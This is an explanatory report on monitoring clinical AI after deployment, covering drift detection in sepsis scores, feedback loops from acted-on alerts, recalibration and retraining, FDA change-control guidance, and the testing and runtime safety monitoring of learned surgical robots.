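A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A hospital that runs one such test on each month's data separately therefore has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of at least one false alarm in a year. If it tests 20 independent measures, the chance is 64% in one month.

With thousands of visits, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, which the hospital sets in advance according to what matters clinically. They also recommend controlling the number of false alarms across many simultaneous checks.

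A sequential test allows the hospital to check after every patient. It compares two hypotheses, here a sensitivity of 80% and a sensitivity of 70%, by keeping a ratio of how well each explains the data:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. For each missed case, multiply it by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, because a miss is more likely if the sensitivity is 70%.
3. For each case that the score catches, multiply it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.
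4. Raise an alarm if the ratio reaches 20.

If the sensitivity is still 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 · 1.5 + 0.8 · 0.875 = 1, so the ratio does not grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The total risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often or long the hospital checks. If the sensitivity is 70% from the start, the alarm comes after about 110 cases on average, or a little over two months.

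The sequential test is slow to detect a change that comes long after monitoring begins. After a year at 80%, the ratio will typically have shrunk to about 0.0000002, and a fall to 70% would then take more than a year to detect. The CUSUM avoids this problem because its total never drops below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes. The sequential test is therefore better suited to the first months after a launch or an update, and the CUSUM to indefinite monitoring.

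### When a useful alert makes the model look wrong

Both methods assume that the recorded outcomes are a fair test of the predictions. This assumption fails if clinicians act on the alerts and prevent the predicted event.

Suppose a model predicts which patients will go into septic shock. Of 1,000 patients, it flags 100, and 40 of these would go into shock without extra treatment. Another 10 cases occur among the 900 patients it does not flag. Its sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%, and its positive predictive value is 40%. Staff now treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the 40 cases. The records show 20 cases among the flagged patients and 10 among the others, so the sensitivity appears to be 67% and the positive predictive value 20%. The model predicts as well as before, but a control chart would raise an alarm. If the treatment prevented every case among the flagged patients,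 the apparent sensitivity would be zero.

This feedback loop makes a good model appear to perform poorly, while the one that a silent trial prevents causes false alerts to be counted as correct. A hospital may have both at once, and their effects do not reliably cancel out.

One remedy is to withhold a small random share of alerts and see what happens to those patients. This measures the model's accuracy without the effect of the alert, but some patients miss treatment that would have helped them. In the example, if the hospital flags 100 patients a month and withholds 5% of the alerts, it needs about 18 months to estimate the positive predictive value to within ten percentage points. By then it would have withheld 92 alerts, and about 18 of those patients would have gone into shock when an alert could have protected them. Such a trial is hard to justify once the hospital knows that the alerts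 work. It is easier to defend while the benefit is uncertain, or for scores just above the threshold, though a trial limited to those scores gives no information about patients with higher ones.

Causal adjustment avoids withholding anything. The analyst looks at flagged patients whom staff did not treat and gives more weight to those who resemble treated patients:

estimated event rate without treatment = (1/N) · Σ y / (1 − e)

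N is the number of flagged patients, and the sum runs over those who went untreated. For each of them, y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise, and e is the estimated probability that a similar patient receives treatment. If staff treat 80% of similar patients, each untreated one counts five times. The method works only if the record contains every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If a doctor leaves a patient untreated because the patient looks well, and the record doesn't mention this, the estimate is too low. If staff treat almost everyone, the estimate depends on very few patients.

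A hospital can instead monitor an intermediate outcome that the treatment does not prevent. Early antibiotics may prevent shock, but a reviewer can often still confirm from cultures and scans that the patient had a serious infection. Doctors look harder for infection in patients with an alert, so reviewers must correct for this by examining a random sample of patients without an alert in the same way, which takes staff time. Counting confirmed infections also does not measure whether the alerts save lives. Time to antibiotics is even easier to measure but has the same limitation, since some of the faster treatment may be unnecessary.

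### Recalibrate, retrain, restrict or switch off

An alarm only shows that something has changed, so the hospital must look for the cause before it alters the model. If a laboratory has renamed a test, repairing the data feed solves the problem, while retraining would build the fault into the model. How fast the hospital must act depends on the size of the change. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift* (2026), an expert group hosted by the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, names the speed and severity of drift as key features in deciding how to intervene.

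Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities without changing the model. The usual method fits a straight line on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds(new) = a + b · log-odds(old)

The intercept a moves all the predictions up or down, and the slope b makes them more or less extreme. Suppose a model predicted 60 cases and only 45 occurred. For low risks, multiplying the odds by 0.75 roughly corrects this. A predicted risk of 6% then becomes 4.6%, which falls below an alert threshold of 5%. Recalibration needs far fewer cases than retraining because it estimates only two numbers. It leaves the ranking of patients unchanged as long as b is positive, so it cannot raise a low AUROC.

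Retraining re-estimates the whole model from newer data. It can restore the model's ranking of patients when inputs or their meaning have changed. For example, retraining on the previous year's data protected the ranking when a hospital changed its record system. But in the studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed, every recalibration method improved calibration after a shift, and retraining often improved it no further. One research group therefore developed a procedure that compares no update, recalibration and retraining on recent data, and selects the simplest option whose performance is statistically indistinguishable from the more complex ones.

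Retraining can also make matters worse. In the septic shock example, the flagged patients had a 40% risk of shock without early treatment, but the recorded rate was 20% because staff treated them early. A model retrained on these records learns a risk of 20%. If the alert threshold is 25%, it stops flagging these patients, staff stop treating them early, and 20 more patients go into shock each month. The next retraining would restore the alerts, and the cycle could begin again. Recalibration can cause the same mistake. Guo and colleagues describe a simulation in which retraining on all available data protected better against biased labels from feedback loops, but older data may no longer reflect current practice.

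Training on new data can also make a model lose what it learned earlier. Guan and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting and warn that an updated model may no longer recognise a rare condition or a particular group of patients. Because these patients are few, the model's overall performance may still improve. The hospital should therefore test a retrained model as if it were new. It can run the old and new versions silently on the same patients, compare their results in each subgroup and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

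The remaining options limit the harm while staff investigate. If the score has become unreliable only in intensive care, the hospital can restrict it to the other wards. If it may be wrong everywhere, or if it produces more alerts than staff can handle, the hospital should switch it off and return to ordinary screening. The approval document should include the thresholds for each step and the name of the person who decides, because a team that has invested in a model may be slow to withdraw it.

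### When a vendor changes a language model

A hospital knows when it retrains its own sepsis score, but it may not know when another company changes the language model behind a product that summarises records or drafts advice. The product's answers can change even though its name and screens stay the same.

Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of this is probably ordinary variation, because language models can answer the same question differently on the same day. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the figure doesn't apply to current ones. Guan and colleagues also cite broader tests in which GPT-4 became worse at following instructions, and they attribute some of these declines to updates meant to improve other abilities.

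The best protection against unexpected updates is a contract that fixes the model's version and requires notice before any change, although vendors eventually withdraw old versions. The hospital can also keep a private set of past cases with agreed answers and regularly run the model on them. Suppose that between two runs on 500 cases, 30 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the model were as accurate as before, both kinds of change would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Running the model on the set twice on the same day, before making such comparisons, shows how much its answers vary without an update. A hospital that repeats the comparison every week needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

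### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer that sells a clinical model as a medical device in the US may need a new FDA authorisation for each significant change. This makes frequent updates expensive and could leave an outdated model in use. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval in advance for specified changes. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

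As Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, reports, a plan has to cover the changes themselves, the method for making them and their effects. For a sepsis model, it might contain the following:

- The description of modifications says that the manufacturer will recalibrate the model once a year, with the same inputs and for the same patients.
- The method specifies which data to use and how many septic patients they must include. It also sets the tests the new version has to pass, such as a minimum sensitivity in each age group, and explains how to install it and return to the old one.
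- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, for instance that a lower predicted risk could silence useful alerts.

The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device. Once the FDA has authorised it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without further authorisation, but only in the way the plan describes. According to Mondaq, the manufacturer also has to document each change, and the final guidance added a section on version control. The manufacturer can't use the plan to release a version that fails one of the plan's tests or includes an unlisted change, such as extending a model for adults to children.

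An update could pass every test in the plan and still remove useful alerts if the labels already contain the effect of treatment. The plan is also better suited to changes that the manufacturer chooses than to those another company may make to an underlying language model without warning. Some decision-support software falls outside FDA regulation, for example because clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations themselves. A hospital that tunes such software can still write a similar plan for its own use.

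### The FDA's work on performance in use

The agency's work on how to measure performance after launch remained unfinished in late 2026. On 30 September 2025, it asked for practical ways to evaluate AI-enabled devices in real use and detect drift (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It also asked what should trigger a response and what the response should be. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request was for discussion only and set no requirements.

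The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life also covers monitoring after launch. The agency put finishing the guidance on a lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

The agency is at an earlier stage with generative AI, including language models. It published a discussion paper in August 2026, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. In the paper, the agency suggests monitoring for drift, repeating benchmark tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of outputs. It also asks how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's model and who should be responsible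 for monitoring. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments in response.

The FDA also asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation if monitoring afterwards were stronger. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that current quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but a generative model's performance may drift without any distinct change. She adds that the agency has suggested a similar trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. She also notes that stronger monitoring rules may require new legal powers.

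## Testing what a surgical robot sees and does

Surgical robots that learn their movements are at a much earlier stage than sepsis scores. A hospital can check a score against thousands of past visits, but Kim and colleagues tested their robot on only eight gallbladders. Developers therefore have to learn as much as possible from few trials. They need to test whether the robot's vision still works when the image changes and whether its movements stay safe over a long task, then repeat the trials under increasingly realistic conditions.

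### Levels of autonomy

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They sorted the robots by how much each does on its own.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
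| 3, conditional autonomy | Also produces a plan for the individual patient | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs whole procedures with little human intervention | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without human involvement | 0 |

Of the three robots at Level 3, one mills bone for knee and hip implants, one guides needles for prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles. A surgeon reviews the plan before the robot carries it out. Only two of the 49 robots had machine learning in their FDA submissions, and they used it for supporting tasks such as steering the camera and taking measurements. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data, including all three at Level 3.

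Competition has grown since then. According to MedTech Dive, surgeons first used Medtronic's Hugo robot in commercial US operations at the start of 2026. Medtronic also won clearance that year for its Stealth AXiS system in spine, skull, and ear, nose and throat procedures, and Stryker introduced a handheld version of its Mako robot for knees. Hugo's arms follow the hands of a surgeon at a console, so it belongs at Level 1. The spread of such machines is not evidence that a learned controller can operate safely by itself.

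Researchers also disagree about the levels. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine carries out a programmed sequence once the surgeon has approved the plan. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0 (no autonomy), while Lee and colleagues put most of them at level 1. A system's level is a poor guide to its risk, which depends on the procedure.

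It is more informative to ask who or what generates the options, selects one, executes it and monitors the result. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* takes these four functions from an international technical report on medical equipment. In most robotic surgery today, the surgeon does everything except part of the execution. The robot built by Kim and colleagues performs all four functions while it clips and cuts, so its tests have to cover all four.

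Controllers of this kind are still used only in laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in human patients.

### What changes the image

A surgical robot sees through an endoscope, a thin camera with its own light. Several common events change the picture:

- Smoke from an electric cutting tool scatters the light, which lowers the contrast and leaves pale patches in the image.
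- Blood covers tissue and instruments and makes the scene darker.
- Wet tissue and metal reflect the light as white spots in which the camera records no detail.
- An instrument or a fold of fat hides the structure that the robot has to find.
- In unfamiliar anatomy the picture may be perfectly sharp, but a shape no longer has its usual meaning, for instance when the artery lies where the duct normally does.

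A surgeon can clear smoke or wipe the lens, but a clearer view won't make up for a robot's lack of training on anatomy like the patient's. Tests for this problem need to include organs with unusual anatomy, which developers often leave out.

The easiest way to test the other conditions is to edit clean images, for instance by darkening them. But a camera in a dark scene also amplifies a weak signal, which adds noise that simple editing leaves out. Videos of real operations show the true effects, but they make it hard to tell what caused an error. For example, smoke appears mainly when a hot instrument touches tissue, so a model may do badly on smoky images because of the smoke or because of where the instrument is.

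### The SegSTRONG-C challenge

In *SegSTRONG-C*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having a robot repeat the same movements under different conditions. They steered its instruments by hand in front of animal tissue and recorded the movements. The robot then replayed them in front of different tissue, in artificial fog, with fake blood and in low light. Since the instruments were in the same positions each time, only the condition could explain a change in a model's score. They also replayed the movements against a black background, which made it easier to outline the instruments correctly.

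Ten teams submitted models that mark which pixels belong to an instrument, a task known as segmentation. The teams could train on 11 clean video sequences, and the organisers ranked the models on three others with blood, smoke or low light. The main measure was the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of instrument pixels the model finds, FP is the number of other pixels it marks by mistake, and FN is the number of instrument pixels it misses. If an instrument covers 10,000 pixels and the model finds 9,000 of them but also marks 1,000 pixels of tissue, the score is 18,000/20,000, or 0.9.

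The table shows results for the two best teams and three existing models that the organisers tested for comparison. UNet++ and Mask2Former were trained on the clean videos. SAM2 is a general-purpose model that received a few marked points in the first image of each sequence.

| Model | Clean | New background | Blood | Smoke | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++ | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
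| Mask2Former | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SAM2 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Team UBCRCL | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Team ICVS-2AI | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

UNet++ and Mask2Former perform almost equally well on clean images but very differently on images with blood, so a test on clean images alone would not have shown which one to choose. Models sometimes mistook white patches of smoke for instruments, while blood made them miss parts of real instruments.

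Both winning teams prepared for conditions that the organisers had announced in advance. UBCRCL trained on images that it had darkened, fogged or partly covered, and added an estimate of depth. ICVS-2AI added realistic smoke with a generative model that had learned from real keyhole operations. The challenge's headline average of 0.94 uses the better of the two teams' results in each condition. Each team alone averaged 0.93.

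Ding and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Without augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, the score of UNet++ fell from 0.87 to 0.68 in smoke and from 0.78 to 0.52 in low light. Adding artificial smoke, red ellipses and darkening to the usual augmentation raised the score to 0.94 in smoke and 0.85 in low light, but hardly changed it in blood. Pretraining on other images also helped, but larger networks were no more robust than smaller ones.

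They also trained UNet++ on images from all the conditions. Its score rose to 0.97 in both blood and smoke, the same as on clean images, so the earlier drop came mainly from not having seen such images in training. In low light it reached only 0.94. A dark image contains less information, and more training cannot restore what is missing. For smoke, extra data equal to 20% of the clean dataset was enough, but blood required about 80%.

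The challenge did not test how the models handle unannounced conditions. It also left out glare, and its instruments moved without touching tissue. An average score can hide a few images in which the model misses an instrument completely. For a robot, how often these misses occur and how long they last matter more than a small change in the average.

### Transfer to other videos and other operations

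A model that works despite smoke in one laboratory may still fail with another camera or in another kind of operation. Ding and colleagues tested SurgSAM2, a version of SAM2 that other researchers had adapted to surgical videos. It scored 0.81 on the clean images, compared with 0.89 for the original SAM2. Ding and colleagues suspect that the videos used to adapt it differed too much from their own, so training on surgery in general may not help with a particular surgical scene.

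They also used CholecTrack20, a collection of videos from real surgery, to test a model that draws boxes around instruments. They scored it by average precision, which is high if the model finds most instruments with few false detections. The model scored 0.76 overall and 0.74 on images with both blood and smoke. The drop was small because the training videos contained both. Without augmentation, the scores fell to 0.61 and 0.50.

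This agrees with the laboratory results, but the training and test videos came from the same collection, so it is not a test at a new hospital. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) points out that developers train surgical models on too few cases, often only dozens, for the models to work well elsewhere. A hospital considering such a model should therefore at least test it on recordings from its own endoscopes.

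*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a test of a robotic assistant in a different operation, a simulated gallbladder removal on a phantom (an artificial model of the body). The same surgeon worked with the robot and with human assistants of different skill. An assistant's performance depends partly on the surgeon, so using only one kept differences between surgeons from affecting the comparison.

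The segmentation results don't show that a robot moves safely. Kim and colleagues' controller turns images into movements without first marking the instruments, so researchers have to add smoke while it operates to find out how smoke affects it.

### Why small movement errors grow

A wrong movement changes the next image the robot sees, whereas a wrong outline drawn on an image does not. Suppose a gripper drifts two millimetres to the left. The next image shows a position that the human operators rarely reached in their demonstrations, so the controller has few examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. That mistake takes it further from the demonstrations. A controller can therefore copy recorded movements almost perfectly and still fail when it acts on its own.

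Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived a limit on the damage a controller's errors can do in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has T decisions, and each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 means the robot is in a bad state. Let ε be the probability that the controller chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits.

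Until its first mistake, the controller sees the same kinds of states as the expert, so the chance that the first mistake happens at a given step is no higher than the controller's error rate at that step. Added up over all T steps, the chance of any mistake is at most T · ε. In the worst case the robot never recovers, and a mistake costs up to T steps. The limit is therefore

expected cost of the controller ≤ expected cost of the expert + T² · ε

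Doubling the length of the task can quadruple the loss in performance. The formula gives an upper limit, and a real robot often does better because many small errors are harmless. But because the loss can grow this quickly, success on short tasks is weak evidence of success on long ones.

### Learning from the robot's own mistakes

The usual remedy is to collect corrections for the states that the robot itself reaches. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed such a method in 2011 and called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

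1. Train the controller on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the controller act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the controller and repeat from step 2.

They proved that after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting controllers satisfies

expected cost of the controller ≤ expected cost of the expert + u · T · ε_N + a constant

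Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε_N is the lowest error rate that a model of the chosen type can reach on all the states collected. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to u · T.

The table compares the two limits when both error rates are 0.1% and an expert could recover from any mistake with five extra steps. It omits the constant.

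| Decisions in the task | Extra cost, demonstrations only | Extra cost, DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 steps | 0.5 steps |
| 200 | 40 steps | 1 step |
| 400 | 160 steps | 2 steps |

The comparison favours DAgger somewhat, because its training states are more varied and the error rate on them is likely to be higher. The more serious problem in surgery is that some mistakes cannot be corrected. After a missed grasp, an expert can open the gripper and try again, so u is small. If the scissors cut the wrong tube, the expert cannot undo the damage, so u can be as large as T and the cost can again grow with the square of the task length. Corrective training is therefore useful for missed grasps and badly placed instruments, but a wrong cut has to be prevented.

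DAgger also requires the robot to make mistakes during training, which is acceptable on a phantom or a dead organ but not on a patient. An expert watching a video also can't easily state the exact movement a robot arm should make. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) solves this second problem by letting people correct a robot in ordinary words, such as telling it which side of a plate to clean. The researchers saved these corrections and used them to retrain the model that chooses the robot's instructions. This model had rarely issued corrections before, although its training data contained them, but after retraining it began to issue them by itself.

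### What the gallbladder trials tested

The recovery demonstrations for the gallbladder robot cover only the mistakes people anticipated. Kim and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the instruction model with language corrections, as they describe on their project page.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the robot's two models in more detail. The high-level model issues the instructions. Every three seconds, it uses the five latest endoscope images to predict the next task, whether the robot needs a correction and, if so, which one. The low-level model receives either the task or the correction. It also uses images from cameras on the instruments to plan about two seconds of movement.

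The high-level model chose the right task 97% of the time and was right 95% of the time about whether a correction was needed. It chose the right correction, out of 18 kinds, 70% of the time. The model makes a decision every three seconds, or 100 in five minutes, so about five would be wrong about whether a correction was needed. Most such errors probably do little harm because the next decision can correct them, but it comes too late if the scissors have already closed.

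During its eight successful runs, the robot corrected some of its own mistakes, such as missing a grasp, moving the clip applier past its target and aiming a clip at both tubes instead of one. It needed people to load clips and change instruments, which a nurse would normally do. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, it moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer. The instruments did not clip or cut in that comparison, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same tissue.

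The training data also contain little real cutting. According to Hansen and colleagues, the operators repeated each task many times on the same organ, using clips that did not lock and not fully closing the scissors, and made a real cut only in the last repetition. With two cuts on each of 34 organs, at most 68 of more than 18,000 demonstrations show a real cut.

The scene was also much tidier than a real operation. People had already exposed the duct and artery before the recordings began. A third robot arm held the organ still, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out. The trials therefore did not test several conditions that a surgeon has to deal with:

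- Bleeding can cover the duct and keeps changing the scene. The red dye in one of the demonstrations changed the colours, but it did not flow from a cut vessel.
- Breathing moves the organs. A patient on a ventilator typically takes a breath every four to six seconds, so the target may move noticeably while the robot carries out a two-second plan.
- The lens can fog up, and other tissue can block the view.
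- The duct and artery may branch or cross, unlike those in the training data.

ZME Science adds that the cameras on the instruments are too bulky for the small openings used in keyhole surgery. Shrinking or removing them would change the images the controller receives, so the researchers would have to repeat at least some of their tests. ZME Science quotes the researchers as saying that the move to living bodies "brings several challenges".

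### Live rabbits and pig windpipes

Yee and colleagues moved to living animals in 2026. They recorded surgeons using ordinary hand-held instruments instead of a robot. Small sensors on the instruments measured the instruments' position and whether the jaws were open. The final controller removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits, after learning from 849 demonstrations on four others.

Much of the work dealt with faults that checking images as correct or incorrect would not reveal. In the first version of the device, the instrument's depth reading arrived about a third of a second late, while its angle reading arrived almost at once, so the training data combined depths and angles from different moments. In simulation, the robot lifted the appendix in 81% of runs with the delays corrected and in 19% without the correction.

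The researchers also withheld the current jaw position from the controller. In the recordings, a closed jaw usually stays closed for the next moment, so a controller given the jaw position learns to keep a closed jaw closed. This predicts the recordings well, but in use the jaw never reopens.

To choose a design, Yee and colleagues ran 31 candidates in a simulated operation, with 16 attempts each. They counted the stages each candidate completed and stopped a run as unsafe if the instrument strained too far from its entry point in the body wall. A candidate's error in predicting recorded movements was a misleading guide to its safety in these runs. Using a pretrained vision model, which they left mostly unchanged, reduced unsafe behaviour about tenfold compared with a standard one. Ding and colleagues also found that pretraining helped with segmentation.

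Results from dead tissue were of limited help in the live animals. A controller trained first on dead rabbits made the same decisions as one trained only on live rabbits. The model for recognising the phase of the operation failed with the new endoscope.

Other work from 2026 was done outside the living body. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) concludes that it is feasible for a robot to help a surgeon with the thread during stitching. In *EndoRSI* (2026), researchers tested controllers that steer an endoscope through windpipes from dead pigs. They used six windpipes in two groups of three and made seven attempts per windpipe with each controller. They also compared the controllers with one experienced and one novice operator, and recorded emergency stops separately from ordinary failures.

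*EndoRSI* treated each windpipe as one independent case and the seven attempts on it as repetitions. If a controller succeeded in all 21 attempts on three windpipes, counting every attempt as independent would give a 95% upper bound of 13% on its failure rate, while counting only the windpipes would give 63%. If attempts on the same windpipe tend to have the same result, the 63% bound is the appropriate one for how often the controller would fail on a new windpipe.

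### From simulation to the first patients

Developers can work towards patients in five stages, each with conditions that the previous one lacked.

| Stage | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many cheap runs, including dangerous ones | Real tissue, cameras and robot arms |
| Phantom | Real cameras, friction and delays | Natural variation between organs |
| Excised tissue | Real organs that differ from one another | Blood flow, breathing and the closed body |
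| Living animal | Bleeding, breathing and moving organs | Human anatomy and disease |
| First patients | Human anatomy, disease and a hospital team | Rare conditions, other surgeons and other hospitals |

Each move to a new stage causes a distribution shift, because the images change and the same movement may have a different effect. A pull that moves a rubber duct by a centimetre may tear a real one, and a small nick that leaves no trace in a dead organ can fill the view with blood in a living one. Success at one stage is therefore a reason to test the robot at the next, but it cannot replace that test.

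Soft tissue is the hardest part of surgery to simulate. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a video model to predict what the camera will see after a given movement, to avoid programming the tissue's physics by hand. The controller chooses a movement based on an image, the video model generates the next 12 images, and the controller uses the last one to choose its next movement. A second model then judges from the finished video whether the task succeeded.

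On stitching tasks with an artificial pad, controllers that did well in the simulator also tended to do well on the real robot. The evidence for gallbladder removal is only preliminary. The gallbladder videos used for training show successes and recoveries but no complete failures, so the simulator may not depict failed operations accurately. The researchers' experiments on the stitching tasks suggest that failures are important training examples. Errors can also build up in the simulator because it generates new images from earlier generated ones.

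A simulator that ranks controllers correctly may still overestimate how often each one succeeds. Researchers can use it to choose which controller to test on real tissue, but its success rates should not count towards the reliability target unless they have been checked against real trials. Zbinden and colleagues consider real-world evaluation essential for final validation.

When a controller fails late in testing, developers should try to reproduce the failure at an earlier stage. If breathing causes a missed grasp in an animal, they can mount a phantom on a moving platform and repeat the grasp hundreds of times. They still need to confirm the repair in a living animal, because the platform reproduces only the movement they anticipated. Animal trials also have to include difficult cases, such as unusual anatomy or controlled bleeding, so that the controller does not encounter the most dangerous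 conditions for the first time in patients.

A silent trial is less useful for a robot than for a sepsis score. A hospital could show the controller live video of human operations and record the movements it proposes without carrying them out. This would test whether the controller recognises human anatomy and works with the hospital's endoscopes. But the surgeon's movements determine every image, so the trial would not test how the controller responds to the results of its own mistakes.

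The first trials in patients should therefore involve tasks in which a mistake is easy to reverse. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* describes camera control and holding tissue out of the way as natural starting points, because they relieve the surgeon of routine work without replacing surgical judgement. Camera control carries less risk, because a surgeon can correct a badly aimed camera within seconds, whereas a robot holding tissue can tear it.

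## Keeping a surgical robot safe during an operation

Even a well-tested robot will sometimes make a wrong movement inside a patient. Three layers of protection can limit the harm. Fixed limits on force, speed and position respond within hundredths of a second. A runtime monitor, a separate component that tracks the robot's behavior and can stop it, responds in about a second. The surgeon is the last layer and may need several seconds to understand what has gone wrong.

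### Limits that do not depend on the model

A short conventional program can check each movement command from a learned controller against fixed limits, and reduce or reject it before it reaches the motors.

- A speed limit caps how far the tool moves in each control cycle. At 50 millimetres a second, the limit in the rabbit experiments, and 1,000 cycles a second, the tool can move 0.05 millimetres per cycle.
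- A force limit stops the robot when a sensor measures more force than the tissue can safely withstand.
- A workspace limit keeps the tool inside a region that the surgeon has marked.

Force limits have to act fast because the force keeps rising until the robot stops. Suppose tissue pulls back with another 0.5 newtons for every millimetre it stretches, and the robot pulls at 50 millimetres a second. If the robot stops 0.02 seconds after reaching the limit, the force overshoots by 0.5 newtons, but if a person takes half a second to stop it, the overshoot is 12.5 newtons. Engineers have to set the limit below the maximum safe force by at least the expected overshoot.

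A robot can stay within these limits and still take the wrong action. Cutting the artery instead of the duct may take no more force or speed, and both tubes lie inside the permitted region. Soft tissue also moves, so a region marked at the start of the operation may later contain something else.

### How far the tool travels before it stops

The distance a tool travels after something goes wrong is

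distance = speed · (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured average of 0.98 seconds between the start of a failure and the runtime monitor's alarm. The table adds 0.02 seconds for stopping. The other delays in the table are assumptions for illustration.

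| Who or what stops the tool | Total delay | Distance at 5 mm/s | Distance at 50 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 0.02 s | 0.1 mm | 1 mm |
| Surgeon watching closely | 0.5 s | 2.5 mm | 25 mm |
| Runtime monitor | 1 s | 5 mm | 50 mm |
| Surgeon who first has to understand the scene | 3 s | 15 mm | 150 mm |

A surgeon who is watching closely can outperform the monitor at catching obvious mistakes, but few people can watch closely for a whole operation.

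Designers can also use the formula to find a safe speed. If an artery lies two millimetres from the tool and the total delay is one second, the tool should move no faster than two millimetres a second. It can move faster in open space.

Scissors close in a fraction of a second, so moving the robot slowly does not give the monitor time to raise an alarm before a cut. To provide that time, the robot could hold the open blades around the duct for two seconds before each cut. With two cuts, this adds four seconds to the operation.

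### A monitor for learned movements

Huang and colleagues tested their monitor on four tasks. Two were simulated, and in the other two a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot pulled tissue aside and inserted a small tube. None involved a patient. The monitor checks whether each new camera image is a normal result of what the robot has just done:

1. It compresses the images into short lists of numbers.
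2. It takes four earlier images and the four movements that the controller has commanded since. From successful demonstrations, a model has learned which images normally come next.
3. It scores how unusual the actual new image is. The model has learned to turn random noise into plausible images, so the monitor runs it backwards to turn the real image into noise. An unusual image ends up far from the centre of the noise distribution, and the score is the square of that distance.
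4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

Engineers set the threshold using successful runs of the robot. For example, an engineer who accepts false alarms in 5% of successful runs could record the highest score in each of 39 such runs and set the threshold at the second-highest of these 39 values. A new successful run then exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time, provided it takes place under the same conditions as the other 39. A new endoscope or unusual anatomy can change those conditions. The method also gives no guarantee about how many failures the monitor misses.

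With a camera near the instrument's tip, the monitor detected 95.6% of failures and raised a false alarm in 2.5% of successful runs. When Huang and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points, detection averaged 93.4% and false alarms 4.7%. The 0.98-second delay covers only detected failures. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for instance by shifting the tissue, adding blood drops to the image or freezing the camera. A frozen image can look normal, but the monitor can detect that nothing moves after a command to move. The detection rate depends on this mix of failures, so it may differ in an operation.

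A false alarm rate of 2.5% per task is high for a long operation. The gallbladder robot carries out 17 tasks in a run, so if each task independently had this rate, 35% of successful runs would have at least one false alarm. If one task in 100 failed, 1,000 tasks would produce about 10 correct alarms and 25 false ones.

The monitor also shares cameras and a pretrained vision model with the controller, so the two may fail together. Because the monitor is designed to detect badly executed movements, it may not flag a smooth, precise cut through the wrong tube.

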